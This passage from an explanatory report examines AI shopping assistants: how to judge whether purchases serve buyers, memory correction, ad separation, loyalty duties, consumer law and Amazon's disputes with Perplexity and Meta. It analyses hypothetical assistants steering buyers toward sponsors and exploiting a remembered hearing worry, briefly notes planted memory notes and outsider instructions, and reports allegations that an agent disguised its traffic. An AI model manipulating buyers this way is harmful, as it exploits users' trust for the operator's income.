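These are all stated preferences, and people may act differently. They may insist on the final say but approve every purchase with a glance, or distrust AI but start using it once a friend saves money with it. So far, behaviour seems to fit the surveys. The retail analyst Andrew Lipsman told Marketplace (*AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works*, 2026) that most consumers use AI to find products and follow deals, then click "buy" themselves. But agents that can complete a purchase are new, and some large shops block them, so people may have had little chance to let AI buy for them.

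### Which measures reveal most about the buyer

The available measures differ greatly in how much they reveal about whether a purchase was good for the person who made it. Here they are in order, with the most informative first:

| Measure | What it can reveal | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Later regret | Whether she is glad she bought the product, after using it | She may not know about a better or cheaper one |
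| Returns | Whether she disliked it enough to send it back | Returning things takes effort |
| Repeat purchase | Whether she chose it again after using it | She may buy from habit, or the assistant may reorder it |
| Conversion | Whether it seemed worth the price at the time | An impulse or a sales pitch has the same effect |
| Spending | How much she paid | A better product and an inflated price look alike |

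Returns rank above repeat purchases here as evidence of buyers' benefit because a buyer has to make an effort to return a product, while an assistant can make repeat purchases by itself. For coffee that a buyer orders by hand, a repeat purchase may be the better sign. Return rates also depend on what people buy. In China's livestream shopping, where hosts sell products on video, buyers return up to half of all clothing, according to an estimate cited by City News Service. An assistant that sold more clothes could therefore have a higher return rate even if its advice was good.

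Conversion can change for reasons that have little to do with the product. *Persuasive or Neutral?* (2025) randomly varied the tone of a travel-planning chatbot for 282 users of an American startup. Users wrote longer messages to the enthusiastic version than to the neutral one, and the paper concluded that the chatbot's style also affected what people bought. Salvi and colleagues had their readers choose between keeping a book and taking cash. That choice is somewhat more informative than conversion because it came after the sale, but the readers had not yet read the book.

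No published company figure seems to measure regret. Even a survey of regret would miss buyers who overpaid without knowing it. To detect that kind of loss, researchers have to compare a buyer's choice with the other products she could have bought.

*Pocket Expert or Placebo?*, a trial registered in August 2026, is designed to test whether an AI assistant helps people choose well and avoid scams across nine choices in simulated second-hand marketplaces. Researchers can decide in advance which offers are scams, so they can score a choice without relying on the buyer's opinion of it. It would be harder to score how comfortable a pair of headphones is over someone's glasses this way.

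## Safeguards in user controls, product design and law

Safeguards that depend on a buyer noticing a problem can protect her only in part, because if she overpays without knowing it, she won't complain, return the product or switch assistants. A safeguard against one problem may also leave another unsolved. A platform can favour a sponsor even when its assistant's memory is accurate, and an assistant with no sponsors can still buy earbuds for a gym that the commuter no longer goes to.

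### Letting users correct what an assistant remembers

The simplest remedy for a wrong profile is to show it to the user. Dash and colleagues note that ChatGPT users could review, update or delete each saved memory. No published trial seems to have tested whether such controls lead to better purchases, for example by giving only some users an editable memory and comparing their purchases with those of other users.

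Narrower tests suggest that corrections help when people make them. On HorizonBench, models did better when the user plainly stated the new preference, but they still made many mistakes, so an accurate record of a preference doesn't guarantee a suitable recommendation.

Users also have to recognise which notes matter. "Likes premium audio" looks harmless in a list, and the commuter may not connect it with her brother's present until the assistant recommends a $300 pair. Corrections also have to last. After a user tells Muse to forget something, the original message can remain in the chat. Any system that rebuilds its profile from old chats could repeat the wrong conclusion unless it also records the correction.

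An assistant could instead ask whether a preference still holds just before acting on it. A sensible rule would be to ask when

chance that the note is out of date × loss from acting on it > trouble of answering

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the commuter has quit the gym, and that in that case earbuds would be worth $80 less to her than the headphones she needs. The expected loss from ordering the earbuds without asking is $16, which justifies a ten-second question. If there is a 5 percent chance that she no longer likes a $6 bag of coffee, the expected loss is at most 30 cents, and the assistant should order it without asking.

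Models may estimate these chances badly, since they often fail to detect when a life event has changed what someone wants. A cruder rule, such as checking all notes more than six months old before any purchase above $50, would need no estimate. The question's wording also matters, because "Are these for the gym again?" makes it easy to say yes, while "Where will you mostly use them?" doesn't suggest an answer. Researchers have yet to test either rule with real shoppers.

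### Keeping information out of memory

Attribution Shield, the tool by Dash and colleagues, predicts what ChatGPT would save and suggests a less personal wording before a note exists. The researchers adapted three openly available models using examples from only five users, either by training the models on about 87 examples or by putting ten in the prompt. Each prediction took less than half a second. Two of the researchers judged the predictions very similar to ChatGPT's real notes in 78 percent of cases with training and 84 percent with examples in the prompt, so some of the tool's warnings would be wrong.

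Dash and colleagues tested reworded messages by asking GPT-4o whether the original or reworded version of about 36 messages better preserved privacy. GPT-4o chose the reworded version in 94.4 percent of cases for the trained models and in all cases for the models with examples in the prompt. With 34 successes out of 36, the true rate for the trained models could plausibly be anywhere from 81 to 99 percent. Dash and colleagues report that over 94 percent of the reworded messages prevented attribution, but the test did not measure whether ChatGPT could still link the information to the user.

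A reworded message can also be more private than the original and still reveal a good deal. "How can I protect my hearing on a loud train?" is less personal than "I'm scared of losing my hearing on the train", but an assistant could infer the same worry from both. Dash and colleagues did not check whether ChatGPT stored a memory after receiving the reworded messages. OpenAI has since replaced the saved memories that the tool learned to predict.

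The tool protects privacy but doesn't keep the profile accurate, and these goals can conflict. A buyer who reveals less may get more stereotyped advice, but the assistant can't exploit a worry it has no record of.

### Separating advice from sales

A one-sided question steered some simulated buyers toward the sponsor, and better notes would not have helped them. A neutral follow-up question removed nearly all of their loss. In the flight tests, a customer's request for a neutral table had a similarly large effect. Both remedies take little effort, but few platforms would add the follow-up question voluntarily, and few buyers would think to request the table.

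A more lasting approach is to separate the part of the system that gives advice from the part that earns money. The ad design by Xu and colleagues does this, and OpenAI describes ChatGPT's ads similarly, but the model would also need to work without access to information about commissions or partnerships. The separation has to cover training too, because a company could train its model on completed sales and so teach it to push purchases, even if the model never had access to advertisers' bids.

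Qiu and Mei explain why visibly separating ads from answers isn't enough. They divide commercial influence into four levels: mentioning a product, framing information about it, redirecting what the user does next, and shaping long-term preferences. Labels work best for the first level. Someone can discount an ad for headphones, but she can't discount an emphasis on sound quality if she never notices it.

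They argue that someone should be able to identify any commercial influence, estimate how much difference it made, and contest it, for instance by opting out. An operator is well placed to make the estimate because it could exclude a random 5 percent of users from every commercial arrangement and compare their recommendations with everyone else's. A regulator could require the operator to run that comparison and publish the results.

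Qiu and Mei also match remedies to the source of the influence: disclosure for paid advertising, antitrust enforcement for platforms that favor their own products, and better security against instructions planted by outsiders. They do not consider all commercial influence harmful, since a promoted product may be the one the buyer needs.

Subscriptions reduce the pressure to earn money from sellers, as in the economic models discussed earlier. A $20 monthly plan brings in $240 a year, as much as a 4 percent commission on $6,000 of purchases. But a company can collect both, so the protection depends on a promise to refuse sellers' money.

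The main objection is that people who can't afford a subscription would keep the assistant that has ads. The audit of ChatGPT's ads found them more often on lower-income accounts. Britain faced a similar problem with human advisers after it banned commission on retail investment advice at the end of 2012. Clients now pay visible fees, and regulators have worried that people with little to invest can't afford advice.

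### Memory that a user can take elsewhere

If a buyer has spent two years teaching an assistant what she likes, she may put up with some steering to avoid starting again. Some technologists therefore propose that people own the memory an assistant builds about them and let any assistant they choose use it. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, has promoted a similar approach with Solid, a system in which people keep their data in personal stores called pods and decide which apps may read them.

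The commuter could then keep one file of preferences and let a shopping assistant see only the lines it needs, such as "wears glasses" and "under $150". If the assistant favoured a sponsor, she could move the file to a rival the same day. By the logic of Hagiu and Jullien's model, easy switching would leave platforms less room to divert their users.

European law already provides part of this. Article 20 of the GDPR lets people obtain personal data they have provided, in a machine-readable format, and in some cases have it sent directly to another company. Under European regulators' guidance, this right does not cover what a company has inferred from the data. So the commuter could take her messages with her, but might have no right under Article 20 to take the profile that an assistant built from them.

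Moving a profile to a new assistant also moves its mistakes. The new assistant might give more weight to "prefers expensive audio" than the old one did, because it would not have the conversation about the gift. A planted note praising an audio shop would also be transferred. Each line would need a date and a source, and companies would have to agree on a format, which the largest ones have little incentive to do. A shop could also offer 10 percent off to anyone who shares the whole file. Buyers who own their profiles could refuse, but many would probably accept.

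### A duty of loyalty

Lawyers and doctors may not use what clients tell them against those clients. In 2016 the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating online companies that collect sensitive information as "information fiduciaries" with similar duties. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog later argued for a broader duty of loyalty, which would bar a company from designing products or using people's data in ways that conflict with the best interests of those who trust it. Such duties suit personal assistants better than most online services, because people tell an assistant what they want so that it will act for them.

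The Data Care Act, a bill that Senator Brian Schatz first introduced in the US Congress in 2018, shows what such a duty could look like. It would bar an online service from using identifying data in ways that benefit the service and disadvantage a user, if the use would also cause foreseeable and material physical or financial harm, or would be unexpected and highly offensive to a reasonable user. Congress has not passed it.

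Lina Khan and David Pozen set out the best-known objection in 2019. A company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, and if the company depends on advertising, it gains from conduct that a loyal adviser would avoid. A strict duty might require the company to change its business, while a weak one might only make the existing business look respectable. Balkin replies that the law often limits how companies may pursue profit and could do so here.

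Even a clear duty would be hard to enforce. A human adviser has a limited number of clients and keeps files on them, while an assistant may give millions of different answers in a day. To show that the company's interest changed those answers, a regulator would have to compare them with what the assistant would have said otherwise, which outside auditors struggle to do.

The duty also requires someone to decide what the buyer's interest is. If she asks for the $190 headphones because she likes their colour, a loyal assistant should buy them, even if a reviewer would consider them a waste of money. If she asked last month for help spending less, loyalty could mean reminding her of that or respecting today's request. Meta-preferences may help settle such cases, but only if she has expressed them. A narrower rule could forbid the assistant to let its operator's income affect its advice. That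 would avoid most of this problem, because no one would have to decide which headphones are best for her.

### The law in December 2026

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act's introductory text says that common and lawful advertising practices do not in themselves count as harmful manipulation.

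The Digital Services Act (DSA) has more specific rules for online platforms, which store content for users and make it public. Article 25 forbids interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, but it does not apply to practices that EU consumer law or the GDPR already covers. Article 26 requires platforms to label ads and identify who paid for them, and forbids them to target ads by profiling people on sensitive data such as health. Article 38 requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer at least one recommendation option that does not use profiling. An assistant inside Amazon's European shop is close to the kind of service these rules were written for. It is less clear how far they apply to a standalone chatbot that answers one person in private.

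The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which applies to businesses more generally, bans misleading and aggressive practices that would affect an ordinary consumer's decision. Since a 2019 amendment, it has expressly banned showing search results without clearly disclosing paid ads or payment for a higher ranking. Under the directive, it is a sign of undue influence if a business knowingly exploits a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair someone's judgment. The European Commission has announced plans for a Digital Fairness Act to address manipulative design and unfair personalisation.

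Britain has similar rules in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The Competition and Markets Authority can enforce them without going to court first and impose fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover. In its March 2026 guidance on AI agents, the authority holds businesses responsible for what their agents do, much as it does for what their employees do, even if another company supplied the technology.

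In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Commission staff wrote in 2023 that people should know when a commercial relationship is behind an AI product's recommendation. Congress has not passed a law specifically about advertising in AI assistants.

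### A remembered worry and a sponsored pair

Suppose the commuter mentioned in March that she was afraid of losing her hearing, and her assistant saved a note. In December it recommends a $190 pair of headphones from a brand that pays the platform, and adds, "With your hearing, I wouldn't risk anything else." A $120 pair limits the volume just as well. The table shows how each law would probably apply.

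| Law | If the assistant hides the payment | If it labels the payment but uses her worry |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Illegal only if significant harm is likely | The same |
| DSA, if the assistant is part of an online platform | Illegal, because platforms must label ads | Illegal if the platform targeted the ad using health data |
| EU and UK consumer law | Probably illegal | Depends on the pressure and on whether the claim misleads her |
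| US law on unfair or deceptive practices | Probably deceptive | Illegal if the claim misleads her or the practice meets the test for unfairness |

Hiding the payment is therefore the easier case for regulators. The assistant's warning may be a separate problem because it implies that the cheaper pair is dangerous. If a reasonable buyer would understand it that way, the warning is misleading even with a label beside it.

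Now suppose the assistant says only that the sponsored pair limits the volume and that she has been worried about her hearing, both of which are true. The AI Act probably doesn't apply, because a loss of $70 is unlikely to count as significant harm. Its introductory text allows for harm that accumulates over time, so the Act would be more likely to apply to an assistant that exploited the same fear for years. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities might also not cover her fear, because it doesn't list ordinary anxiety and her fear might not count as a disability.

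If the note "worries about her hearing" counts as health data, the DSA bars a platform from using it in a profile to target ads, even when the ads are politely worded and clearly labelled. The GDPR also generally requires explicit consent before a company uses health data for this purpose. But a company might argue that the note describes a mood rather than her health.

American regulators would have to show substantial injury. The Federal Trade Commission has long accepted that a small loss to many people can qualify, and if a million buyers each lost $70, the total would be $70 million. The company would reply that the commuter could have compared the two pairs herself, but that defence is weak if the company's service is comparing products. Under the Data Care Act, the commission could also ask whether people would find this use of the note unexpected and highly offensive, a test that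 seems to fit what went wrong better.

All of this assumes someone can prove that the note affected the recommendation. The buyer sees only the advice, so a regulator would need the company's records of what the assistant retrieved and which commercial arrangements applied.

### Bringing an outside assistant into a shop

An assistant that works only for the buyer would avoid many of these conflicts, but shops can try to keep it out. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser whose AI assistant logs in to customers' Amazon accounts, compares products and places orders. According to Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026), Amazon alleged that Comet's requests looked like ordinary browsing and continued after repeated warnings. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law from 1986, and a similar California law.

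Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction in March 2026, apparently with some reluctance. According to PPC Land, she said at the hearing that "people ought to be allowed to bring these kinds of shopping assistants in" but that she was "kind of stuck" with such a broad statute. The injunction never took effect because higher-court orders suspended it during the appeal.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the ban on 4 August. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) explains that the court held that the law applies to a person who gains access to a computer and that Comet's assistant is a tool, so the customer was the one visiting Amazon. The court also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. It said a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals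 Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). In September the court left the ruling in place, as MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The court limited its ruling to the anti-hacking laws and the facts before it, so the ruling does not give buyers a general right to bring an assistant. The court noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The law professor Eric Goldman points out that this could leave users exposed if Amazon enforced those terms against them. He sees a difficult trade-off because people may break rules they never read if every website can set legally binding barriers, but website operators need some power to keep out hostile traffic.

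On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse agent and told customers that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating its Conditions of Use. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said at Muse's launch that the agent can use passwords and payment methods without seeing them.

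Amazon also argues that outside agents bypass its personalisation and show people products without regard to their shopping history. This may sometimes be a real loss, since Amazon has years of purchase records. But Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* reports that Amazon says Muse can open order histories when a user tells it to. The commuter might also prefer an assistant with no record of the $280 pair she bought for her brother.

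Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It says its own tool for buying from other shops identifies itself and lets brands opt out. If agents identified themselves, a shop could more easily tell a customer's agent from an attacker, but it could also more easily exclude the agent or show it different products from those a person would see.

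Advertising gives Amazon another reason to resist, since an agent that goes straight to the best product can skip the sponsored ones. Amazon earns $68.6 billion a year from advertising, nearly a tenth of its revenue, according to *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026). Herrera reported on 25 November that Meta and Amazon were discussing a deal, with search results and advertising as the main issues. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said that outside agents would have to offer a "fair exchange of value". If that meant showing Amazon's sponsored products, the commuter could use her own assistant on Amazon, but it would be less useful to her.

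Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity also continues. In an amended complaint in September, Amazon accused the company of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. Such details matter because the court had relied partly on Comet sending information through the customer's device instead of connecting Perplexity's servers directly to Amazon's. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on 1 December that a federal judge had dismissed parts of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. Whether buyers may use an assistant on Amazon could therefore depend on their device.
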